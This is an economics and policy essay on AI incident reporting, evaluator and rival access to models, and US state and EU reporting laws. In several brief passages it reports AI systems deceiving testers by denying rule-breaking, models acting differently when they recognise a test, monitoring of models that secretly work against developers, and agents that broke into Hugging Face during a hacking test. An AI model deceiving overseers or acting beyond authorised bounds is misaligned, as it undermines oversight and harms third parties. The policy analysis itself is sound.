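With $b_1 = d = t = 1$ and $\ell = 0.5$, each firm shares 10% of its information when $b_2 = 0.2$ and 40% when $b_2 = 0.8$. A firm with no competitor ($b_2 = 0$) shares nothing. In this example, both firms would earn the most if they shared everything, because each would gain more from the other's reports than it would lose from leaks. A mandate could therefore help both, even though they already share some information voluntarily.

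Gal-Or and Ghose also find that larger firms share and invest more, since they have more sales to gain. In their model, sharing and investment reinforce each other, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model sharing replaces a firm's own spending. If firms join a sharing group one after the other, they share more and both earn higher profits than if they decide at the same time, which Gal-Or and Ghose attribute to tacit collusion.

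For AI, the result depends on whether customers notice the sharing. A business that buys an AI service may care whether its supplier learns from other developers' accidents. If most users never hear of the reports, the effect on demand will be weak, and developers will have more reason to cut their own safety work. Even when sharing reassures customers, their confidence is useful only if the reports are honest. Dishonest reports could leave customers worse off by leading them to pay more for a safety improvement that hasn't happened.

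### Audits and penalties

A regulator can punish a developer for hiding an incident only if someone discovers it. Suppose a report would cost a developer 10, and auditors discover 20% of unreported incidents. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the fine exceeds 50.

But a developer can also avoid learning about incidents. Suppose it has an incident every other year. Monitoring costs 4 a year and catches each incident in time to prevent a loss of 12. The fine for an unreported incident is 60. The table shows the developer's average yearly cost.

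| Developer's choice | No duty to report | Duty, but ignorance is an excuse | Duty, and ignorance is no excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and report | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Monitor and conceal | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not monitor | 6 | 6 | 12 |

A developer with no duty to report monitors for incidents but does not disclose them. If the law requires it to report only the incidents it knows about, it stops monitoring. This is worse than having no law, because nobody learns about the incident in time to prevent the loss. If the law also penalizes the developer for not knowing about an incident, it monitors and reports.

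The middle column assumes that auditors can tell whether a developer knew of an incident. *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) assumes that they cannot. A developer that conceals an incident can then claim ignorance. A law that accepts this excuse has no effect, while one that rejects it also fines developers that monitored carefully and still missed something.

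Laube and Böhme conclude that, even under optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help to reduce losses, it may be difficult to set a penalty at which mandatory reporting benefits society. Firms don't report if the fine is low, and in the example a fine high enough to make them report also falls on honest firms.

Penalties also affect how firms divide their security budgets. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, find that a duty to report can lead firms to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. One likely reason is that a firm can avoid a fine by finding and reporting its breaches, even if it has just as many of them. Some enforcement practices shift spending towards prevention. Laube and Böhme also identify conditions under which the duty raises welfare.

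An AI regulator could make it harder for developers to claim ignorance by requiring them to keep logs. Auditors could then check whether a developer had read its logs and reported what they showed. A developer could still record very little or misjudge what it saw.

### Rewarding accurate reports

The regulator could instead pay for accurate reports, as Ni and colleagues propose for banks in their model of money laundering. Each bank sees only part of a criminal's transactions, so banks could catch more criminals by combining what they know. They train a shared detection system without exchanging customer records, but a bank can distort what it contributes.

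Banks have a competitive reason to limit their monitoring for crime. Stricter monitoring delays payments, freezes some innocent customers' accounts and reduces privacy, so customers move to banks that monitor less. If a bank has a fraction $D$ of all customers, a small increase in monitoring lowers $D$ by about $\alpha D(1-D)$ per unit of monitoring, where $\alpha$ measures how much customers dislike monitoring. With $\alpha = 1$ and a 30% share, raising monitoring by 0.1 lowers the bank's share by about 2.1 percentage points. Its rivals gain those customers and also benefit from the reduction in crime. An AI developer that screens requests for misuse may likewise turn away legitimate users, who then go to a competitor.

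In the proposed scheme, a bank states the probability $\hat y$ that a transaction is criminal. Investigators later establish the truth, $y$, which is 1 if it was criminal and 0 if not. The bank then earns a score of

$$1 - (\hat y - y)^2.$$

A bank that believes the probability is $q$ can expect a score of

$$1 - q(1-q) - (\hat y - q)^2.$$

The bank earns the most on average by reporting $\hat y = q$. If it believes the probability is 70%, an honest report earns 0.79 on average, while a report of 50% or 90% earns 0.75. Economists call a formula with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*.

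Ni and colleagues give more weight to transactions with more money at stake. They also count every report a bank made before investigators confirmed a crime, so a bank that warned early earns credit for longer. Banks could receive this credit as cash, lower regulatory penalties or better access to the shared detection model.

A bank has an incentive to report honestly only if its report does not affect the chance that investigators check the transaction. Otherwise, it could report a low probability, avoid an investigation and never receive a bad score. In banking, a police inquiry or an unpaid loan may reveal the truth regardless of what the bank reported. An outside victim may expose an AI incident such as the Hugging Face breach, but a failure inside a developer's tests can stay hidden. A regulator could reduce this problem by having evaluators examine a random sample of each developer's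 logs and scoring the developer on those cases.

The scheme also works best with many members. In the model, investigations depend on the combined reports of all banks, so one bank among a hundred can hardly reduce its own costs by underreporting. Suppose the cost of an investigation equals the weight on the score, and each of $m$ members has equal influence. A member that believes the probability is $q$ would then report

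$$q - \frac{1}{2m}.$$

With 100 members, it would report 69.5% instead of 70%, and with three it would report 53%. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so a regulator would need larger rewards, or investigations that don't depend on the developers' reports.

The reward must also outweigh what a member loses by revealing information to competitors. Ni and colleagues use a version of the Shapley value that depends on a bank's links to other banks rather than its size, so they suggest larger rewards for banks that do a lot of business with other banks. A comparable rule for AI developers might give larger rewards to those whose systems resemble many others, since more developers could learn from their failures.

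### How far a mandate can backfire

Ni and colleagues compare four regimes, in which banks work alone, share voluntarily without rewards, share under the reward scheme, or share everything under a mandate. They rank the regimes by welfare in Proposition 4, where welfare includes the banks' detection benefits and their costs.

| Competitive cost of detection | Ranking, from lowest to highest welfare |
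|---|---|
| None | Working alone, voluntary sharing, reward scheme, mandate (ties are possible) |
| High | Voluntary sharing, working alone, reward scheme, mandate (the last two may tie) |
| Above a further threshold | The mandate falls below the reward scheme |

The paper's abstract claims more than this: that under some conditions, mandates without suitable incentives reduce welfare below the level that banks reach alone. In the proposition, unrewarded *voluntary* sharing reduces welfare below that level, while the mandate only yields less welfare than the reward scheme.

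Even the result on voluntary sharing is open to question. Ni and colleagues argue that when competition is intense, banks submit such poor reports that the shared model is worse than each bank's own. But a bank that is free to leave could go back to its own model. They use this point themselves to show that voluntary sharing does no harm when detection brings no competitive disadvantage. Their argument fits better where banks have to join but can choose what to report.

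The simulation also uses this kind of mandate, in which banks must take part but can distort what they send. In the proposition, by contrast, banks under a mandate send fully informative reports.

| Simulated arrangement | Members taking part | Share of best attainable welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | None | 54% |
| Compulsory sharing without rewards | 7 of 7 | 56% |
| Voluntary sharing without rewards | 5 of 7 | 62% |
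| Sharing with rewards for accuracy | 7 of 7 | 87% |

In the simulation, the mandate does slightly better than no sharing but worse than voluntary sharing, which suggests that a mandate without rewards achieves little. The proposition, by contrast, ranks voluntary sharing below no sharing when competition is intense.

The apparently large gain from rewards comes from artificial data. Ni and colleagues used a public set of more than a million transactions over ten days, fewer than 1% of them criminal. The seven members were national or regional markets, such as Germany and China, rather than rival banks. The welfare figures also depend on the estimated costs of investigations, leaks and competition.

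In a separate test of detection, Ni and colleagues set the level of underreporting themselves, by scaling each member's contribution down by a fifth. Members that worked alone missed 22% of criminal transactions. Sharing with underreporting reduced this to 20%, and honest sharing to 10%. But honest sharing also raised the rate of false alarms from 2.8% to 5.7%. If AI developers shared warnings in this way, they might catch more dangerous behaviour but also block more harmless use.

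The largest member was not the most valuable either. When Ni and colleagues left out the United States, which had the most transactions, the shared model scored higher on their main accuracy measure, although it missed slightly more crimes. A mandate aimed only at the largest AI developers could similarly leave out the logs that would help others most.

### What breach-notification laws have achieved

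Laws that require companies to report data breaches provide some empirical evidence. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, studied American states that adopted such laws at different times. Using reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average.

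This benefit is modest and may not have come from shared lessons. The laws mainly require companies to tell the people whose data they lost. Those people can then watch their bank accounts or block new loans in their name, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to send these notices. Neither effect requires one company to learn from another's breach. People can do less to protect themselves from many AI failures, so notifying them may help less with AI.

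The number of reports is a poor measure of a reporting law's success. Nieuwesteeg (2013), in *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws*, separates a law's effect on the number of notifications from its later effects, and criticises the assumption that cause and effect are easy to establish. Suppose companies have 20 breaches and report 5 of them in the year before a law, then have 12 and report 9 in the year after. Reports have risen by 80%, although breaches have fallen by 40%.

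To judge an AI reporting law, a regulator would need to estimate how many incidents developers don't report. It could compare their reports with incidents that outsiders discover independently. If outsiders find ten incidents at one developer, and the developer had already reported six of them, it is probably reporting about 60% of its incidents. The estimate will be too high if the incidents that developers tend to report, such as those that affect customers, are also easier for outsiders to find.

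## Model access for evaluators, customers and rivals

Someone with access to a model can look for failures before they do harm, while an incident report describes a failure that has already happened. Access also lets outsiders check claims that the developer would rather leave unchecked. The risk to the developer depends on who gets access. An independent evaluator may publish a poor result, and a business customer may be building a competing product. A rival developer may find a dangerous flaw, but it may also copy what the model does well.

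### Why good developers invite inspection

Suppose customers cannot judge a model for themselves, so they pay for the quality they expect. Three developers have models worth 90, 60 and 30, and an evaluator with access can prove what each is worth at no cost. If no developer admits the evaluator, customers pay each of them the average, 60. The developer with the best model would rather admit the evaluator and earn 90. Customers then know that the other two models are worth 45 on average and will pay only 45 for either, so the second developer admits the evaluator too. Only the developer with the weakest model keeps the evaluator out, and customers can infer from this that its model is worth 30.

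Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed the argument. If it fully applied to AI, developers would give evaluators access without a law requiring it.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that unravelling stops partway when disclosure is costly. Suppose an evaluation costs a developer 20 in staff time and lost secrets. The best developer still discloses, because it keeps 70 after that cost and would earn 60 by staying silent. The second-best stays silent, because it would keep 40 by disclosing and earns 45 by not doing so.

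| Quality of the model | Developer's payoff, disclosure voluntary | Developer's payoff, disclosure compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | 70 |
| 60 | 45 | 40 |
| 30 | 45 | 10 |
| Total | 160 | 120 |

A mandate hurts even the second developer, although the evaluation proves that its model is better than customers thought. Customers pay 180 in total either way, so the developers' combined loss of 40 is the cost of two more evaluations. The mandate raises total welfare only if users' better choices are worth more than 40.

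Mandatory sharing of model access can raise or lower total welfare, depending on how much harm it prevents. Suppose a hospital picks at random between two developers that disclose nothing about their models, and patients suffer harm worth 100 if it picks the weaker model. The expected harm is 50. A mandate that lets the hospital avoid the weaker model prevents that harm, so if the mandate's other effects lower welfare by 40, total welfare rises by 10. If the harm from the weaker model were 60 instead, the expected harm would be 30 and the mandate would lower total welfare by 10.

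The figure of 40 may overstate the cost to society. If 15 of each developer's 20 is business that moves to a competitor, the competitor's gain offsets that part of the loss, so two more evaluations cost society only 10.

A subsidy could also achieve the same result for less money. The second developer would disclose voluntarily if an evaluation cost it less than 15, so a subsidy of slightly more than 5 would be enough. Only the weakest developer would then not disclose, and customers would know all three qualities after two evaluations instead of three. This works only if customers notice which developer has not disclosed and infer that it is the weakest. They may not, since a small developer might not disclose because no evaluator had time for it.

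### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same access employees have. Mint reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. People in the industry call evaluators with this access *embedded evaluators*.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, long before a test of the final version could have caught them. The risk also depends on how a company monitors its models, which an outsider cannot learn by querying one. And a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face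 case supports the argument.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, began receiving employee-like access in October. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can study this material and publish only its conclusions. In the three-developer example, this would lower the cost of disclosure, and the second developer would volunteer if the cost fell below 15.

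UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Other evaluators get less access. Some may still publish without approval, but those that carry out narrow reviews, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission.

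METR may also say what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. This matters because readers who know about a cut can draw conclusions from it, much as customers do from a developer's silence. Without this disclosure, a report could look favorable only because its worst findings had been removed.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The four firms can see unfinished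 models, source code and training data, but only as far as each evaluation requires.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. The difference matters most for problems nobody has thought of yet, because an evaluator whose access depends on a defined task is less likely to find them.

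The companies also worried about leaks to each other. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text of reports. One proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any such rule must allow one organisation to work with both.

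Evaluators may also be less independent when the developer they assess pays them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

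All these arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised independent evaluations. A company can therefore choose a lenient evaluator, narrow the task or decline to renew the agreement after a bad report. A mandate could remove those options and bring in developers that would otherwise allow no outside evaluation beyond any audits that existing statutes require. But it could not increase the number of qualified evaluators. METR works for both companies, which suggests there are few, and suddenly requiring every developer to be evaluated might lead to superficial reviews.

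### When a customer is also a competitor

Many companies build products on a model they reach through an *API*, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. The developer may also sell a competing product built on the same model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) studies how such a developer treats these customers.

The provider decides how good a service to give its own app and a rival's. Service here includes speed, reliability, features and the length of text the model accepts. Worse service for the rival drives some users to the provider's app. But it may also drive the rival away altogether, in which case the provider loses the rival's fees. If $q_U$ is the service the provider gives itself and $q_i$ the service it gives the rival, the most profitable gap is

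$$q_U - q_i = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left\{\alpha m_U s_U\,[(1-s_U)+s] - \frac{p\rho\eta}{q_i}\right\}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Share of an app's quality that depends on the provider's service | 0.8 |
| $m_U$ | Provider's profit per user of its own app | 2 |
| $s_U$, $s$ | Shares of all users held by the provider's app and by the rival's | 0.5 and 0.4 |
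| $p\rho\eta$ | Access fee, times the probability that the rival buys access, times how strongly that probability responds to service | 0.042 |
| $\gamma$ | How steeply the cost of better service rises | 1 |

The first term in the braces is the provider's gain from attracting users, 0.72 here. The second is the fee income it puts at risk, 0.42. The gap is therefore 0.30, with service of 0.40 for the provider's own app and 0.10 for the rival's. (The example takes the market shares as given.)

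A higher fee gives the provider more to lose if the rival leaves, so the rival gets better service. With nothing else changed, the service the rival receives rises from 0.10 to 0.17 if the fee doubles and falls to 0.06 if it halves. A law that capped access fees, as the European decision caps the price of Google's search data, would strengthen the provider's incentive to give the rival poor service, so it would need to regulate service as well as price.

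Besanson divides the welfare loss into three parts. The first is the lower quality that the rival's users get, which he calculates as

$$\alpha s\,(q^{\text{best}} - q_i)$$

for each rival, where $q^{\text{best}}$ is the best service level for society. The second arises because a rival with fewer users invests less in its own software. The third comes from users who switch to the provider's app only because the rival's app has become worse. His formula for the best level, $\alpha s(1-s)/\gamma$, gives 0.19 in the example, so the first part is 0.029. However, this does not subtract the provider's cost of better service, 0.013, which would offset nearly half of it.

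He calculates his dollar estimates by multiplying the number of users by an assumed yearly loss per user, rather than from these formulas. For ChatGPT, he assumes a loss of 18 dollars for each of 900 million users, or about 16 billion dollars. Including Google and Microsoft, his central figure is 66 billion dollars a year, with a range of 35 to 95 billion. He describes these figures as illustrations, but the one for Google is hard to reproduce, since 12 dollars for each of 5 billion users comes to 60 billion, not the 45 billion he gives.

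Besanson also puts the gap at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, but his stated values cannot produce these numbers. Under his formulas, the gap cannot exceed the provider's service to its own app, which is at most $\alpha m_U/4\gamma$, or 0.08 for Google and 0.09 for OpenAI. The likely cause is that he enters profit margins of 0.40 and 0.50, which appear to be shares of revenue, where the formula needs profit per user in the same units as quality. (The example uses a profit per user of 2 because the model's pricing rule implies it for an app with half of all users.) He notes that public data as of April 2026 contained no systematic measurements of real gaps. His model therefore gives a reason to look for discrimination but no evidence of how much there is.

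### What equal access would change

Besanson proposes requiring a provider to serve rivals about as well as it serves its own products. The requirement would apply if other companies depend on the service, the provider competes with them, they cannot easily switch, and an audit finds discrimination. Auditors would send identical requests through the provider's own app and through the API, then compare speed, errors and limits. The provider could still treat customers differently to prevent abuse or reward large orders.

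The effect depends on how the law defines the duty. The next table gives the provider's most profitable response to different rules in the example, with market shares and fees held fixed.

| Rule | Service for the provider's app | Service for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gap of at most 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Equal service | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| At least 0.20 for the rival | 0.40 | 0.20 |

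The provider can comply with an equal-service rule by making its own app worse. In this example it mostly does so, and the rival gains 0.07 while the provider's users lose 0.23. A minimum standard for rivals avoids this, but a regulator would have to decide what counts as adequate service and update the standard as models improve. Besanson argues against strict equality because a provider that cannot profit from its own infrastructure would invest less in it. He suggests allowing a gap of 0.10 to 0.15, though he does not derive this range from the model.

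The case for any such duty is weaker if customers can change providers easily. A rival that can send its requests to another company's model will leave if service deteriorates. But a provider may offer generous terms at first and worsen them once customers have built their products around its model.

Providers can also withhold their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual cyberattack capabilities. Such restrictions can both protect the public and hurt competitors. Besanson would allow them if the provider publishes its reasons, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and states the conditions for a wider release. He thinks Anthropic met these conditions, partly because its partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft.

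### The Cursor dispute

A provider can also cut a customer off. On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future ones, including Astra. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership.

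OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust as the reason for withdrawing its models. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This practice is called *distillation*, and OpenAI's terms forbid it. But OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex, and the market research firm IDC (2026) thought the withdrawal would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. Both motives may have contributed, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

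The damage to Cursor would probably have been small. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could have kept using those models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. Anthropic, whose Claude Code also competes with Cursor, said it would keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. These alternatives made Cursor far less dependent than the rival in Besanson's model. Truell still complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be neutral infrastructure. European law would have offered little help, because its rules on switching cloud services protect only customers who choose to leave a provider, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

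In November, OpenAI extended its deadline for cutting off Cursor, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that kept the access in place. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that Cursor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

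An equal-access duty would have spared developers three months of uncertainty. It might also have weakened OpenAI's bargaining position, since the threat to leave presumably helped it win the new protections. Such a duty would therefore need to let a provider refuse a customer that breaks its terms, and a regulator or court would need to check that the breach is real. A small start-up in Cursor's position would benefit more from the duty because, unlike SpaceX, it could not negotiate with OpenAI as an equal.

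### Rivals as testers

The main reason for a developer to keep rivals away from its model is distillation, in which they train their own models on its outputs. But rivals are also among those best qualified to test it. Suppose a leader and a laggard test each other's models, and each finds a flaw whose repair is worth 4 to the other. If the laggard can also distill the leader's model, it gains another 3 and the leader loses 6.

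| Arrangement | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing without protection | −2 | 7 | 5 |
| Testing with rules that prevent 80% of the copying | 2.8 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

The leader will agree to the tests if the rules prevent at least a third of the copying. A mandate without such rules would raise total profit but leave the leader worse off. With them, both developers gain from the tests and may need no mandate. They could still test too little if most of the benefit goes to the public, because neither would consider that benefit when deciding how much to test.

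Mint reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic's were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. Each company therefore had something to learn about its own models. The comparison may not hold for later models.

A rival has a stronger motive to find faults in a developer's model than an evaluator whom the developer pays. It also has a motive to exaggerate them, so customers should want to see its methods. If the two companies publish evaluations of each other's models, the threat of retaliation could discourage exaggeration, but it could also make both companies more lenient.

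In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had discussed a legally binding agreement on further tests. They and their lawyers held the talks earlier in the year, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither could have kept the other's data.

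Mint described the negotiations as still under way. Ehsan (2026) claims in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal fell through after reaching the contract stage, a stronger claim than The Information's headline makes. None of these accounts reports a signed agreement.

The ban on keeping data guards against distillation, because a company cannot train on outputs it has deleted. The tested company would have trouble confirming the deletion, but it could also limit the number of requests, since training a model usually takes far more outputs than a safety test. Neither rule stops testers from remembering what they learned. The ban also makes it harder for a tester to defend its findings if the other company disputes them, because the tester has no records. An independent evaluator could keep a sealed copy of the records for such disputes.

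Giving testers access to commercial models adds little risk of copying, because anyone with an account can already query them. xAI, for example, trained on OpenAI's outputs without any testing agreement. The added benefit may also be modest unless testers get something ordinary customers don't, such as a version with some safeguards switched off.

Mandatory access would add most if it covered unreleased models, because testers could still prevent harm from internal use or release. Developers also most want to hide these models, and in a close race a rival that learned how capable they were might cut its own safety work. An evaluator embedded at the developer could test the models without revealing their capabilities to rivals. A law could also let rivals submit tests for the evaluator to run, and require the developer to respond to any serious failure.

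## Who must report under present laws, and how the burden falls

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. None of these laws requires a developer to give rivals access to an unreleased model. Incident reports go to government offices, which keep them confidential, while the public gets safety documents that the developer may redact.

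Lawmakers make four choices that determine how a reporting law distributes burdens and benefits. They choose which developers must report. They choose what triggers a report, which affects how often developers must report and whether the government learns of a problem before it does harm. They choose who receives the report, which affects how much business the developer could lose by reporting. Finally, they choose whether other developers receive the lessons from these reports.

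### Fixed costs and thresholds

Much of the cost of reporting does not depend on a developer's size. Every covered developer needs someone who knows the rules, staff who watch for incidents, and a procedure for filing on time. Suppose these cost $2 million a year, and a developer's profit before paying for them is 20% of its revenue.

| Annual revenue | Share of profit lost, no threshold | Share of profit lost, threshold of $500 million |
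|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $200 million | 5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The threshold limits the cost of complying to the two larger developers, which can easily afford it. Without the threshold, the duty could drive the smallest developer out of business, and the largest might gain some of its customers.

Exempting a small developer lowers total welfare if its reports would have been worth more than $2 million a year to everyone else. Revenue is a fair guide to what a developer can afford, but it doesn't reliably show how dangerous the developer's models are, because a start-up that has raised billions of dollars may train a very capable model before it sells anything.

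A threshold also gives developers a reason not to cross it. At $500 million in revenue, the developer in the example earns $100 million and has no duty to report. At $505 million, it earns $101 million but pays $2 million for reporting, which leaves $99 million. It needs $510 million in revenue to get back to $100 million. In general, the width of the range in which crossing the threshold lowers profit equals the fixed reporting cost divided by the profit margin. Here that is $2 million divided by 0.2, or $10 million.

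A developer whose revenue doubles every year passes through that range in about ten days, so few fast-growing AI companies would limit their growth for this reason. They might still move a contract from December to January, which could postpone some duties by a year, because duties under the American state laws depend on revenue in the previous calendar year.

Thresholds based on computing power work similarly. If a developer plans a training run 10% above the threshold, and the extra computing would add only $1 million to its profit, it will stop at the threshold to save the $2 million. A developer can also stay below the threshold by training more efficiently or by learning from a rival's outputs. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including some far behind the leaders.

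### What the laws require

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The last column combines the EU's AI Act with the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Articles 51, 78 and 101 of the act set the threshold, confidentiality rule and penalty. In the code's safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the act.

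| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 training operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
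| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

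In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state laws distinguish between a *frontier developer*, which has trained a model above the computing threshold, and a *large frontier developer*, which also had more than $500 million in revenue. Both must report incidents, but only large frontier developers face the fines in the table, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue would not be fined for failing to report. The revenue figure includes affiliates, so a developer cannot avoid the fines by splitting into smaller companies.

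New York also originally used computing to define large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the duties in the first version were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

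The smaller fines may be too low to make a large developer report. In the earlier audit example, outsiders discovered 20% of unreported incidents. At that rate, the expected fine for concealing an incident is $200,000 when the full fine is $1 million, so reporting saves the developer money only if it costs less than $200,000. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which would make reporting worthwhile at any cost up to €120 million. These figures leave out the damage to a developer's reputation if someone exposes the concealment.

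New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes. Each developer pays a "pro rata" share, but neither act specifies whether that share depends on revenue. Suppose a scheme costs $6 million a year and covers six developers, one with $600 million in revenue and five with $20 billion each. The smallest would pay $1 million a year if shares were equal and about $36,000 if they were proportional to revenue.

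Illinois adds the largest new cost. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the act's safety and transparency rules. Neither California nor New York requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents but may forbid copying and note-taking. The developer then publishes the report with redactions, and the act entitles state agencies only to a redacted copy. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees the unredacted material.

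The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. For companies of their size, an audit is a small expense that may help them win customers' trust, so their support is weak evidence that the audit requirement would suit a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue.

### What counts as an incident

The three states define a *critical safety incident* in the same way. One occurs if someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights and this causes death or injury, or if the developer loses control of a model with the same result. Harm from a *catastrophic risk* also qualifies, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

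The fourth trigger applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The EU's rules cover less extreme events. Under its code of practice, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

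European reports must also contain more than Californian ones. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, lists the required contents as the chain of events, the harm, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis. Developers update the report every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. This form takes less work to complete, but another developer could learn little from it.

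### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

GovAI notes that California's law was already in force, but officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The reason may be that three of the law's four triggers did not apply, since there were no known deaths or injuries and no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The fourth trigger, deception, is more open to argument. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of the company, but someone would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this materially raised the catastrophic risk.

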